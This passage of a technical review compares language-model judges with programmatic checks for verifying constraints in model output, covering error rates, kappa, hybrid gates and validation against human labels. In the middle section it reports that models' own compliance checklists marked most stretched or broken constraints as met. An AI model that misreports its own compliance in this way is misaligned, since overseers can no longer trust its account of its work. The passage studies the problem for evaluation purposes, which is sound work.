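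A judge can have high overall accuracy and still miss violations. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had people label 653 constraints as met, partly met or not met. The responses met 555 of them, so a judge that passed everything would be right 85% of the time. The judges tested included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those with good overall accuracy weren't always as reliable at detecting constraints that a response had broken or only partly met. In one example, the prompt asks for two sentences without the letter e, and the response includes "A fox hops near a lone tree", a violation that a search for one character would catch immediately. Lee and colleagues also found that the more accurate judges weren't always the more consistent ones, and that letting a judge reason first improved its accuracy but didn't always make its verdicts more stable.

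Long documents make the problem worse. *LIFT* (2026) compares language-model judges with people on 305 pairs of a constraint and a response. The response met the constraint in 227 pairs and violated it in 78. When given the whole request and the whole response, Gemma-4-31B passed 292 pairs, so it missed at least 65 of the 78 violations even if all 13 of its rejections were correct. Judges given only the passage that the constraint applied to all did better than those given the whole document, whichever models were used. The researchers concluded that the judges mostly failed to find the relevant passage and could assess it well enough once they had it. The human annotators also saw only these short passages, which may have favoured the passage-only judges a little.

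The constraints in this test had to be checked by reading, so a program couldn't have replaced the judge, but it could have helped. For example, if a request limits what may appear in the second paragraph, a few lines of code can extract that paragraph and send only that to the judge.

### Tests in which judges do well

Some studies report almost perfect judges. The highest figure comes from *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use websites. A GPT-5.1 judge and grading programs agreed on all but one of 768 runs by a strong agent (99.87%). In a separate check on 200 runs, a human agreed with the judge 98.5% of the time.

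However, the judge received the correct answer and only had to decide whether the agent's answer matched it, for example whether "2" matches "Two". The agent also succeeded in 98.6% of the runs, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with the programs nearly as often. Only about 11 runs tested whether the judge could detect a failure. The result is good evidence that a judge can match short answers against a key, but weak evidence that it can find a broken constraint in a page of text.

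*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) paired 500 constraints from real conversations with 500 tasks and had strong models write two answers to each, one meant to satisfy the constraint and one meant to violate it. Four open judges judged 91.5% to 94.9% of the answers correctly. They caught over 98% of the violations but accepted only 85% to 91% of the compliant answers, so they were too strict, unlike the overly lenient judges in the previous studies.

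The design explains much of this difference. A model that deliberately breaks a 50-word limit may write 200 words, while one that tries to meet it and fails may write 53. Evaluators normally see the second kind of error, which is far harder to catch. Canaverde and colleagues also removed constraints on which three judges often disagreed, then tested those same three judges and a fourth. However, they checked only some of the answers by hand, so a few that they counted as compliant may have broken their constraint and deserved rejection.

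The best judge accepted 91.1% of compliant answers. If its rejections of the rest were mistakes, those errors would compound when a request has several constraints. With five hard constraints and independent errors, the judge would pass a fully compliant answer only about 63% of the time.

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) compared programs with language-model judges on research proposals that models had written from briefs. The briefs contained 234 hard constraints, such as budget caps and minimum sample sizes, and programs could test 104 of them. The programs and the judge agreed on 96.3% of 2,981 checks, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.16.

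Both numbers are correct. Kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The programs flagged 0.5% of the items and the judge flagged 3.9%. They agreed on 96.3% of items, but at those rates they would agree on about 95.6% even if each flagged items at random, so kappa is only (0.963 − 0.956) / (1 − 0.956), or 0.16. These rates also imply that both flagged the same item only about ten times in nearly 3,000 checks, so almost all of their agreement was on items that neither flagged.

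The judge's mistakes don't account for all of this disagreement. The judge could mark a constraint as "stretched", while the programs only compared numbers. When Kruthof counted only clear violations, kappa rose to 0.37. The programs also agreed poorly with people, again with a kappa of 0.16, on a smaller set of 172 items. A research plan mentions many numbers, and a program can easily miss the relevant one.

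The comparison between the judge and people is more worrying. On 486 items that both assessed, people marked 27 constraints as violated and the judge marked none. One possible reason is that the judge, unlike the people, also saw a checklist at the end of each proposal in which the model assessed its own compliance. These checklists were close to useless. They mentioned 229 of the constraints that the judge had found stretched or broken, and marked 223 of them as met. A program that compares a budget figure with a cap wouldn't be affected by the checklist.

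### Newer judges, and judges that run code

Stronger models clearly miss fewer violations, as the range from 0.251 to 0.681 in *IF-RewardBench* shows, but the verdict still depends on which model is the judge. In Kruthof's study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same proposals, and GPT-5.4's scores for meeting the constraints were 0.535 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 4. A gate that required full marks would reject far more proposals with the stricter judge. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also reports substantial noise when leading models check detailed criteria for research reports and code. Taking the majority verdict from repeated checks helped, but each extra vote helped less. Checking several criteria in one request was cheaper but somewhat less accurate.

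Language models may be better at writing a check than at carrying it out. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) compares programs written by language models with a panel of judges that included GPT-5.4. The judges received each layout as structured data or an image. The programs did better under all four methods of combining the verdicts, by a factor of 1.2 to 7. In one task, the judges accepted posters that broke explicit rules about text alignment. The panel also included weaker models, so the result doesn't show how GPT-5.4 would have done alone.

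A judge that can run code gets some of the same benefit. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method for training judges to write and run programs while they grade, because judges that only read remain limited on tasks that need exact computation. In Liu and Wang's example with the letter p, access to a counting program was enough to correct the verdict. Running code should remove most counting errors, provided the judge does so whenever it needs to count. It helps less with the other failures, such as checking the wrong passage, marking a partly met requirement as met, or relying on the response's description of itself.

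A judge that writes its own checks is already a kind of hybrid, but its checks can vary from one draft to the next. It might count "hand-thrown" as one word in the first mug description and two in the second, and so give different verdicts on drafts of the same length. A developer can avoid this by writing the word counter once, and it takes almost no compute to run. Benchmark designers still work this way. *ComplexIF* (2026) uses programs to check every format constraint and a judge only for instructions that depend on meaning.

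## How often deterministic checks are wrong, and what an error costs

A deterministic check repeats its errors on every rerun, so rerunning it can't reveal them, as it may with a language-model judge whose verdicts vary. Someone has to compare the check's verdicts with the original request. Where researchers have done this, few errors came from bad counting. Most arose because the program received the wrong text or because someone wrote the requirement too narrowly. Many requirements also have no check.

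### Correct answers that a program misreads

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* contains a detailed audit. Its author, Mariya Vasileva, gave models constraints such as an exact word count or a banned letter and scored every answer by program. An early version had 30 checking programs. Vasileva went through all 55,962 failures they reported and found 5,733 doubtful ones (10.2%), in eight classes:

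| What went wrong | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A closing note broke the rule | 3,721 | An essay without the letter j ends with a note about avoiding "j" |
| Formatting marks counted as text | 892 | The program takes an asterisk for the first letter of a bold word |
| Code inside the answer | 503 | Full stops in the code count as sentence endings |
| Numbered lists | 379 | The full stop in "1." ends a sentence |
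| Several right answers, one accepted | 234 | The clues of a logic puzzle fit two solutions |
| Numbers written as words | 126 | The program finds no numbered list in "one. Mouse, two. Rabbit" |
| A different list or code style | 124 | The bullets are asterisks instead of the dashes requested |
| An extra word in a label | 92 | "is above" where the program expects "above" |

The counts add up to 6,071, so some failures presumably belong to more than one class.

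Not all of these are clearly program errors. The instruction about the banned letter said that it must not appear anywhere, with "no exceptions", so a closing note that contains the letter does break the rule. The program is wrong only if some later step removes the note before anyone reads the answer. Whether the largest class consists of errors therefore depends on which text is treated as the answer. The notes also affected some models far more than others, and caused 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on the banned letter.

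Ten programs had no discrepancies, though the paper includes two of them only "arguably" because they rejected asterisk bullets and indented code. The other eight include the checks for a forbidden word, required words and an exact number of characters. Most of the ten don't need to divide the text into sentences, a step where many of the other programs went wrong.

The 10.2% figure is the share of failed checks in which the answer was correct. For a gate, the chance that a correct answer fails is more useful. The audit covered 82,628 checks, of which about 26,700 passed. If all of those passes were right, the programs rejected 5,733 of about 32,400 correct answers, or roughly 18%. Telling models to write in plain text and put the final answer between markers, and scoring only the marked text, would remove the first two classes and, by the same arithmetic, lower the rate to below 4%.

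Vasileva adopted the markers, but they caused a new error. Some models quoted the instruction about the markers before answering, and the program took the text after the first marker instead of the last. This affected at least 7,581 scored results. Vasileva found the error in a second audit, which covered an enlarged set of 36 programs. Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked samples of near misses, and Vasileva reviewed what it flagged. The audit also showed that the program for reading puzzle answers had wrongly failed 1,051 of them. Correcting this would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on those puzzles from 15% to 59%. Vasileva fixed both errors and rescored the answers, but left a third error in place, which accounts for about 27% of the sampled failures on a list-ordering task.

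Both audits covered only failures, so they could find false rejections but not false passes. To test for false passes, Vasileva used 444 requests that are impossible to satisfy, such as one that bans the letter e and requires the word "telephone". An answer that passed every check would have exposed a mistake, but no answer passed. The paper calls the programs "airtight" on this evidence, which is too strong, because an answer to an impossible request is rejected as long as one of the checks works, and a program that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

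### Tests that demand more than the request

Software tests are the most widely used deterministic checks of model output. For example, SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks from real projects, grades a model's code by running the tests from the original fix. Those tests can require details the task never mentions, such as the exact wording of an error message. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a paper on detecting such tests, calls them "overspecified".

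OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly to remove this problem, and audited it again in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). It examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so faulty tests may account for much of the 19% it left unsolved.

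OpenAI had by then encouraged developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), OpenAI described a similar audit of that benchmark, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder reported that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some tests may be too weak, and a model may sometimes guess the unstated detail.

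*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned version, reports a still higher figure, having repaired or retired 480 tasks, or 66%. The problems included tests of behaviour that the instruction never states, weak tests, instructions that gave away or contradicted the tests, and faults in the software that ran them. Some of these problems let wrong solutions pass, so the 66% is not a rate of false rejection. The work took 23 engineers a total of 404 hours, or about 50 minutes for each affected task.

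Developers on working software projects wrote these tests to confirm one particular fix, but a benchmark uses them to judge every possible fix, so their origin doesn't guarantee their quality.

### Requirements copied wrongly

A program can also correctly enforce the wrong requirement. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) gives the invented example of a family that needs a car with at least six seats. The model records six seats as a fact of the request but then lists a minimum of five as the constraint. A check built from that list would pass five-seat cars. The paper's prototype includes a check for changed numbers like this, which requires no judgement about which car is best.

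One research brief in Kruthof's study excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the minimum as 1,000 in its first proposal, kept that number to the end and marked the constraint as met. Kruthof asked the model five times along the way to repeat the constraints word for word, and it gave the right number three times and 1,000 twice. An evaluator that took its settings from either of the wrong answers would have accepted counties with as few as 1,000 residents.

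Such slips seem to be rare when a model only has to copy. Kruthof had Claude Opus 4.6 regrade the last restatement in 228 conversations with three other models. When only exact matches counted, those three models reproduced 99.4% to 100% of the items. Turning a sentence into settings is harder than copying it, since "fewer than 100 words" and "at most 100 words" need different comparisons. A simple safeguard is to have a program confirm that every number in the checks also appears in the request.

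### Requirements that no check covers

A deterministic check misses every violation of a requirement it doesn't test. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (Ozaki, 2026) tested a 220-line program on an invented manuscript with 40 planted violations of a real journal's instructions for authors. Using only text patterns and arithmetic, the program found 31 of the violations in under a tenth of a second. It raised no false alarms on a corrected copy.

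The program missed nine of the 40 violations, and only four of those required someone to interpret a statement. Three concerned layout, which a program could check if it had the original file instead of plain text. One required a journal's official abbreviation, which is in a public catalogue, and one concerned which section something belonged in. More software could therefore catch five of the nine. The best language model found 36 violations, including all nine that the program missed, so together they found all 40. The four that the model missed included a 134-word caption where the limit was 100.

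The program would probably score lower than 31 out of 40 on real submissions, because Claude Code, an AI programming tool, both planted the violations and wrote the program, with Ozaki reviewing its work. The test also used only one manuscript, and one clean copy is little evidence about false alarms.

In Kruthof's research briefs, programs could test 104 of the 234 hard constraints, but this overstates the coverage. For 14 of the 104, the program tests only one clause. Seven others only define a term, so the program can check whether the proposal repeats the definition but not whether the proposal follows it. Most of the rest concern the design of the study. Banned methods are hard to detect by searching for their names, because a proposal that promises "no agent-based models" contains the banned phrase.

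A program also can't check a numerical limit unless the answer contains a value to compare with it. A promise to stay within a $50,000 budget doesn't give the proposal's cost, so Kruthof's programs don't count a repeated limit as evidence. They found a usable value in 2,981 cases and only the repeated limit in another 1,335.

Sometimes a check can't reach a verdict because information about the world is missing. Hallak and colleagues used official vehicle records to check 3,129 car recommendations against requests for a particular transmission or type of drive. They confirmed that 356 met the requirement and 34 violated it. The other 2,739 (88%) were unresolved or fell into other categories, mainly because the exact version of the car was unclear or evidence for the buyer's market was missing. In a similar check of headphone connections, only 129 of 924 answers (14%) were undecided.

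A check like this needs a third verdict, "unknown", and the developer has to decide how the gate handles it. Rejecting every unresolved car would have thrown out almost nine in ten recommendations, while accepting them all would have meant the gate tested almost nothing.

### Checks written by a language model

Nobody can write a program in advance for every requirement users might have, so some systems have a language model write the checks for each request. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called NSVIF. A model first lists the constraints in the request and how they relate, for example that meeting either of two is enough. It then classifies each constraint as logical, such as a word count, or semantic, such as a positive tone. It writes a Python program to check each logical constraint and a short prompt for a judge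 to check each semantic one. If a program crashes, the model gets three attempts by default to repair it. If those fail, the judge checks that constraint too. A solver, software that evaluates logical formulas, combines the verdicts.

Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 labelled pieces of writing, of which 391 met their instructions and 429 did not. All the methods below used GPT-4.1:

| Method | False passes | False rejections |
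|---|---|---|
| One judge for the whole request | 347 (81%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| NSVIF with a judge for every constraint | 81 (19%) | 49 (13%) |
| NSVIF with programs | 23 (5%) | 18 (5%) |

The percentages are shares of the violating and the compliant texts. The system made 41 errors in total with programs, compared with 130 using only judges.

Of those 41 errors, 23 were false passes, and all of them occurred because GPT-4.1 changed the text while handing it to the checking program, and the changed version met the instruction. Of the 18 false rejections, one had a similar cause, 16 were wrong verdicts from a judge (four of them after a program had failed), and one came from a constraint that the model had invented. None of the 41 errors came from a program miscalculating on the correct text. The most common error is easy to prevent, because ordinary code can pass the text to the checker without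 involving a model. However, the test used only eight types of logical constraint, and more unusual requests would be harder to program.

With GPT-4o-mini, a small model, NSVIF did worse than a plain judge and accepted only 24.5% of the compliant texts. The model identified the constraints well but misclassified at least one of them in 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, it treated "the topic is education" as logical and wrote a program that searched for the word "education". The program worked as written, but it would reject an essay on schools that never used the word. Both models are old, but deciding what to leave to the judge is still a separate step that can fail.

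Developers can test the checks before using them. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) have a model write one program for each constraint. The program must run and score above 80% on six model-written test cases, so it must pass at least five. Otherwise, the model writes a new program.

This rule removes broken programs but can't guarantee good ones. Suppose a program gives the right verdict on 70% of texts and the six cases are a random sample. It gets at least five right with probability

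6 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3 + 0.7⁶ = 0.42

so a model that keeps writing programs of this quality will have one accepted after two or three attempts. A program that is right 90% of the time passes with probability 0.89, and one that is right 98% of the time with probability 0.99, so the test barely separates them. The one case that a program may fail could also be the important one, such as a text of exactly 50 words. And if the model misunderstood the request when it wrote the program, it may well have misunderstood it in the same way when it wrote the test cases. A few cases written by a person would be a better safeguard.

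### What the errors add up to

The rates in the following calculations are invented for illustration. Suppose a check wrongly rejects a good output with probability *a*. If a request has *k* such checks and their errors are independent, the share of good outputs lost is

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

Six checks that each wrongly reject 2% of good outputs will together reject 11.4% of them (1 − 0.98⁶) if their errors are independent, but only 2% if they all reject the same outputs. Real errors often overlap. In Vasileva's tests, about 27% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's responses lacked the answer markers, so the programs scored the model's reasoning along with its answer, and those responses tended to fail every check at once.

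False passes have a different cost, because they leave violating outputs among the survivors. Let *p* be the share of candidates that comply and *b* the probability that the check passes a violator. The share of violators among the survivors is then

(1 − p) · b / [(1 − p) · b + p · (1 − a)]

The table compares a program that has 2% false rejections and 1% false passes with a judge that has 5% and 18%. The judge's false-pass rate is close to what Zhao and colleagues measured for texts over their length limit.

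| Of 100 candidates | Gate | Compliant survivors | Violating survivors | Violators among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 comply | Program | 68.6 | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| 70 comply | Judge | 66.5 | 5.4 | 7.5% |
| 10 comply | Program | 9.8 | 0.9 | 8.4% |
| 10 comply | Judge | 9.5 | 16.2 | 63% |

The program's advantage is greatest when most candidates break a rule, which is common when a request has many difficult constraints. Across the 15 models that Vasileva tested, answers to requests with eight constraints met all eight only 5.7% of the time.

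False rejections become the larger problem when most candidates comply. If 70 of 100 candidates are compliant, the program rejects 31.1, including 1.4 compliant ones, so 4.5% of its rejections are mistakes. With the same program, that share rises to 28% when 95 candidates are compliant and 67% when 99 are. A check that was good enough for a weak model can therefore be wrong in most of its rejections once the model improves. This effect probably contributed to the trouble with SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found faulty tests in most of the problems that strong models still failed.

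### Errors that more drafts can't fix

A check with a false rejection rate of 2% might reject a random 2% of good drafts on every request, or it might reject every good draft on 2% of requests and work perfectly on the rest. An audit with one draft per request would show the same rate in both cases.

The difference appears when the model writes several drafts for one request. If the errors are independent, the chance that the check rejects all of eight good drafts is 0.02⁸, which is practically zero. If the check instead rejects every good draft for 2% of requests, the chance stays at 2% however many drafts the model writes.

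Vasileva's case of numbers written as words is an error of the second kind. Some requests asked for a numbered list and also banned digits. A correct answer had to write the numbers as words, but the list check recognised only digits, so no answer could pass both checks. The later version of the benchmark never combines the two constraints, but a product's developer can't control which constraints users combine.

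Extra drafts can make the result worse. Suppose a customer wants the price of the mug in words, but the program searches for "$24". Drafts that follow the request fail, and only drafts that ignore it can pass. Generating more drafts makes it more likely that one of these passes, and the evaluator then returns it as a success.

When the program wrongly rejects a draft, even a perfect judge can't correct the error, because it ranks only the drafts that passed. If the judge also has to confirm the word limit, though, it may catch an overlong draft that the program passed.

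### Appeals, looser parsing and weaker penalties

One remedy is to have the judge review the drafts that the program rejects, as Huang and colleagues did for answers to mathematics problems. The table continues the example with 70 compliant and 30 violating drafts, and assumes that the program and the judge err independently. In the last row, the program can return "could not read this" instead of a failure, and only the drafts with that result go to the judge. These are half of the compliant drafts that the program would otherwise have rejected and 5% of the violating drafts.

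| Arrangement | Compliant survivors | Violating survivors | Violators among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 68.6 | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| Judge alone | 66.5 | 5.4 | 7.5% |
| A draft must pass both | 65.2 | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| Every rejected draft goes to the judge | 69.9 | 5.6 | 7.5% |
| Only unreadable drafts go to the judge | 69.3 | 0.6 | 0.8% |

Sending every rejected draft to the judge recovers 1.3 good drafts but loses almost all the benefit of the program. The share of drafts that violate a constraint returns to 7.5%, the same as with the judge alone. Sending every rejection to the judge makes sense only when the program rejects many good answers or the judge rarely accepts bad ones.

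Allowing appeals only when the program may have parsed the text incorrectly, such as when it couldn't find a list, keeps most of the benefit. A word count of 63 against a limit of 50 wouldn't qualify. In Vasileva's second audit, between 33% and 59% of the near misses on constraints about the order and length of sentences were false failures, so near misses on checks that depend on splitting text are good candidates for appeal. Near misses on plain word counts are usually real failures.

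Looser parsing corrects the check itself instead of adding a second judgement. A program can ignore bold marks, read "one" as "1" and accept any valid solution to a puzzle. The change applies to every draft, so it also corrects errors that more sampling can't. But each allowance can create false passes. For example, the loose score of Zhou and colleagues deletes an opening line that the customer will still see. It is safer to delete the line from the product as well, so that the program checks the text people will receive.

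If a check remains doubtful, a developer can stop using it as a gate and have it lower the quality score instead. Hallak and colleagues' check for made-up facts compares the words and numbers in an answer with those in the request. It flagged 59% to 99% of answers, depending on the model, and a simple paraphrase can trigger it. Used as a gate, it would reject almost every answer from some models. A small deduction could still help to separate two otherwise equal answers, if the check flags made-up facts more often than paraphrases.

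This works for a preference, but not for a binding requirement. If the program that checks a binding requirement is unreliable, it is better to repair it or have the judge give a separate yes or no on whether the requirement is met.

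## How to test a hybrid against human labels

Whether to repair a check, loosen it or stop using it as a gate depends on how often it is wrong, and a developer can find that out only by comparing its verdicts with a person's. The judge needs the same comparison. Since the two parts fail in different ways, a full test takes three measurements:

| What to measure | Question for the person | What it misses if used alone |
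|---|---|---|
| The gate, on passed and rejected outputs | Does this meet the requirement? | Whether the judge ranks the survivors well |
| The judge, on survivors | Which of these two is better? | Good drafts that the gate threw out |
| The final choice, on whole sets of drafts | Which would you use, if any? | Which part caused a mistake |

With only the second measurement, a hybrid could look perfect even if its gate rejected the warmest mug description every time. With only the third, a faulty gate can go unnoticed, because wrongly passing a 58-word description doesn't affect the result if the judge prefers another draft.

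Some published tests compare only one part of a hybrid with human labels. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used programs to check 13 kinds of constraint and a language-model judge to check eight. Two experts labelled 250 responses, but only on the judge's constraints, so their labels can't show whether the programs were right.

### Agreement and chance

Suppose an evaluator and a person each accept or reject the same 200 outputs:

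| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator accepts** | 155 | 15 | 170 |
| **Evaluator rejects** | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| **Total** | 160 | 40 | 200 |

They agree on 180 outputs, or 90%. But the evaluator accepts 85% of outputs and the person accepts 80%, so even if both decided at random at those rates, they would both accept 68% (0.85 × 0.80) and both reject 3% (0.15 × 0.20). Chance agreement is therefore 71%, and

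κ = (0.90 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.66

An evaluator that accepted everything would agree with this person 80% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

Kappa doesn't distinguish false passes from false rejections. The evaluator in the table passes 15 of the 40 outputs that the person rejects (37.5%) and rejects 5 of the 160 that the person accepts (3%). If it made 5 false passes and 15 false rejections instead, kappa would still be 0.66, but the false-pass rate would fall to 17% and the false-rejection rate would rise to 9%. For a gate, these two rates are more useful than kappa. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, similarly reports the share of human-labelled failures that the judge catches and the share of its flagged failures that are real. For the evaluator in the table, these shares would be 62.5% and 83%.

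It is best to publish all four counts, as *CheckerBench* (2026) does for its judge. Across 600 comparisons, agreement was 92.7% and kappa was 0.85. *SAGE* (Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly higher agreement, 93.3%, but a lower kappa of 0.81. Its system extracts rules from company documents, checks their structure with a program and has a judge approve them. The experts accepted most of the rules in the test, which raised the agreement expected by chance. The paper's other figures imply that the judge approved about a fifth of the rules that the experts rejected.

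### Rejected outputs need labels too

Labelling only the outputs that passed, which are the ones users see, would reveal the 15 false passes in the example but none of the five false rejections. It would also miss the 25 correct rejections, so nobody could calculate what share of bad outputs the gate catches. Statisticians call this verification bias. The travel experts in Qu and colleagues' study, for instance, saw only itineraries that had passed the gate.

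Rejections are often rare, so a random sample contains few of them. A team can deliberately label a larger share of the rejections if it then scales the results to match the full set. Suppose a gate passes 1,700 outputs and rejects 300, and a person labels 100 of each. The person finds nine violations among the passed outputs and 17 compliant outputs among the rejected ones. Scaling these counts to the full set gives an estimated 153 false passes and 51 false rejections, and a kappa of 0.65. Without scaling, kappa would be 0.74, because rejections make up half of the sample but only 15% of the full set.

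### Measuring the judge among survivors

A judge's correlation with people usually falls when the test covers only survivors, even if the judge is exactly as good as before. Suppose the judge's score equals the person's score plus a random error. If σ is the standard deviation of quality and e that of the error, the correlation is

r = σ / √(σ² + e²)

With σ = 20 and e = 15, r is 0.80. If the gate removes mostly poor outputs and σ falls to 10 among those that pass, r falls to 0.55 with the same errors. The judge has not got worse, but the lower figure reflects its task in a hybrid, which is to score only the outputs that pass the gate.

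Correlation also ignores a constant difference. If a judge scores every draft 20 points lower than a person does, its scores still correlate perfectly with that person's. The difference is harmless if the judge only ranks drafts, but not if it applies a pass mark. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people, but only 27 of those 36 passed a comparison based on kappa.

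Disagreement among human annotators limits how high any of these figures can go. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed on 86.7% of verdicts, and pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9%, so the judge had little room to improve. Purpura and colleagues' judge agreed with two experts at rates of 0.82 and 0.83, well short of the 0.94 rate at which the experts agreed with each other. The experts in Qu and colleagues' study agreed with each other on only 72% of pairs.

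An evaluator can, however, agree with a person more often than two people agree with each other. Suppose each question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each person independently picks the right one 90% of the time. Two people then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A perfect evaluator would agree with one person 90% of the time and with the majority of three people 97% of the time. Majority labels therefore make it easier to tell a good evaluator from an excellent one.

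How ties are scored can change the result as much as the choice of judge. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs and picks the person's favourite in 40, the other draft in 20 and neither in 40. Its accuracy is 67% if ties are excluded, 60% if each counts as half right, and 40% if they count as wrong. In Qu and colleagues' comparison of five judges that scored itineraries one at a time, Claude Opus 4.6 was the least accurate when its ties counted as wrong (43%) and the most accurate when they were excluded (62%). Half credit is fairest for a hybrid that has to return one draft, because the software will break the tie at random. Human ties matter too, and dropping the pairs on which people disagree leaves only the clearer cases.

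### Why the final choice needs its own test

A judge can agree reasonably well with people overall and still be poor at choosing between drafts of the same text. Landesberg (2026, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and compared its scores with reference scores supplied with the data. The correlation was 0.47 across all responses but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Some prompts get good responses from every model and others get poor ones, so much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help to choose between responses to the same prompt.

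The judge's top choice was the best response 31.6% of the time, when guessing would give about 25%. Landesberg also calculated that the judge achieved 21% of the improvement that always choosing the best response would give over choosing at random. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs were tied. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking the same judge to compare the two responses directly reduced ties from 60% to 4%.

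### Small samples and tuned weights

The results from the 200 labels in the first example are less precise than they seem. The 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.51 to 0.80. The false-pass rate of 37.5% comes from only 40 outputs, and its interval runs from about 24% to 53%. Serrao and colleagues had 150 labelled queries, and their hybrid's kappa was 0.096 higher than its judge's alone, with an interval for the difference from −0.066 to 0.257.

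Only the outputs on which two evaluators differ provide evidence about which one agrees more often with human labels. Suppose a hybrid and a judge alone differ on 30 of 200 outputs, and the human label matches the hybrid's verdict on 20 of those 30. The hybrid's agreement rate is five percentage points higher, but 30 fair coin tosses would split 20 to 10 or more unevenly about one time in ten. Several verdicts on one output provide less evidence than the same number on different outputs, because they tend to be right or wrong together. *ComboShoppingBench* allows for this by resampling whole cases when it calculates its confidence intervals.

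A team can't use the same labels to set weights or thresholds and to test how well those settings work. Suppose a developer tries 20 sets of weights on 100 labelled pairs, and each set has a true accuracy of 60%. If the sets' errors are independent, the best set will score about 69% by luck. Similar weights make similar errors, so the real effect is usually smaller. Sedigin and colleagues chose their thresholds on the same 120 documents they used to report results, to keep the full variety of documents for calibration. Qu and colleagues fitted 13 weights but used cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the weights on some of the labels and tests them on the rest.

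### People change their criteria while grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine developers use a tool that builds evaluators from code checks and judge prompts. The outputs they were evaluating were lists of well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. Five of the nine wanted new criteria once they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Two of the developers first required every listed item to be a proper noun, then decided after reading more outputs that it was enough if most were. Another wasn't sure whether "Nike" should count if the tweet contained only "#Nike".

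Some of the disagreement between an evaluator and a person can therefore come from the person changing their mind. And if people relax a rule because the model keeps breaking it, compliance appears to rise even though the outputs are the same. The obvious remedy is to settle the criteria on a pilot set and regrade everything after any change, although Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely.

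Several participants also distrusted their own grades on measures such as word count, which are hard for people to judge but easy to check with code. For a word limit, the human label should come from a careful count with a word processor, with a person deciding only what counts as a word.

### Can the judge replace a person?

No fixed kappa shows that a judge is good enough, because the achievable kappa depends on the task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the judge with individual people instead. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test then leaves out one person and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that person agrees better with the others. If the judge and both of the others chose draft A but the person left out chose B, the judge wins that item. A tie counts as a win for both.

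The judge beats a human annotator if its share of wins is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. The allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests. At least one model passed on nine of ten datasets, although success varied widely between tasks.

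This test requires the same people to label many of the same items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's and measures how much the agreement within the group changes. By default, disagreement may rise by a tenth, so if human agreement is 0.60 on a scale like kappa's, it may fall to 0.56 when the judge's label is substituted. In simulations, 88% of judges that were more accurate than the people passed with 100 items, and 98% passed with 200. Yes-or-no labels need more items. On real data, only 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed with the default prompt.

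Both tests suit the quality stage better than the gate, because matching a typical person is a reasonable standard for judging warmth but a poor one for counting words. A pass means little if people barely agree. Omar and colleagues found that a judge that answers at random can pass when human agreement is below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

### How many labels an automatic evaluator saves

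Teams often want to know what share of all outputs is acceptable. They can have a person label a random sample, or run an evaluator on everything and use the human labels to correct for its errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) works out when the second method needs fewer labels.

As before, p is the share of outputs that are acceptable and b is the evaluator's false-pass rate. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of acceptable outputs it accepts. The evaluator accepts a share q = s·p + b·(1 − p) of all outputs, so

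p = (q − b) / (s − b)

In the example with 200 outputs, this gives (0.85 − 0.375) / (0.969 − 0.375) = 0.80, which is correct. But s and b are themselves estimates from human labels, and dividing by a small s − b magnifies their errors. For the same precision, the number of labels needed without the evaluator, divided by the number needed with it, is

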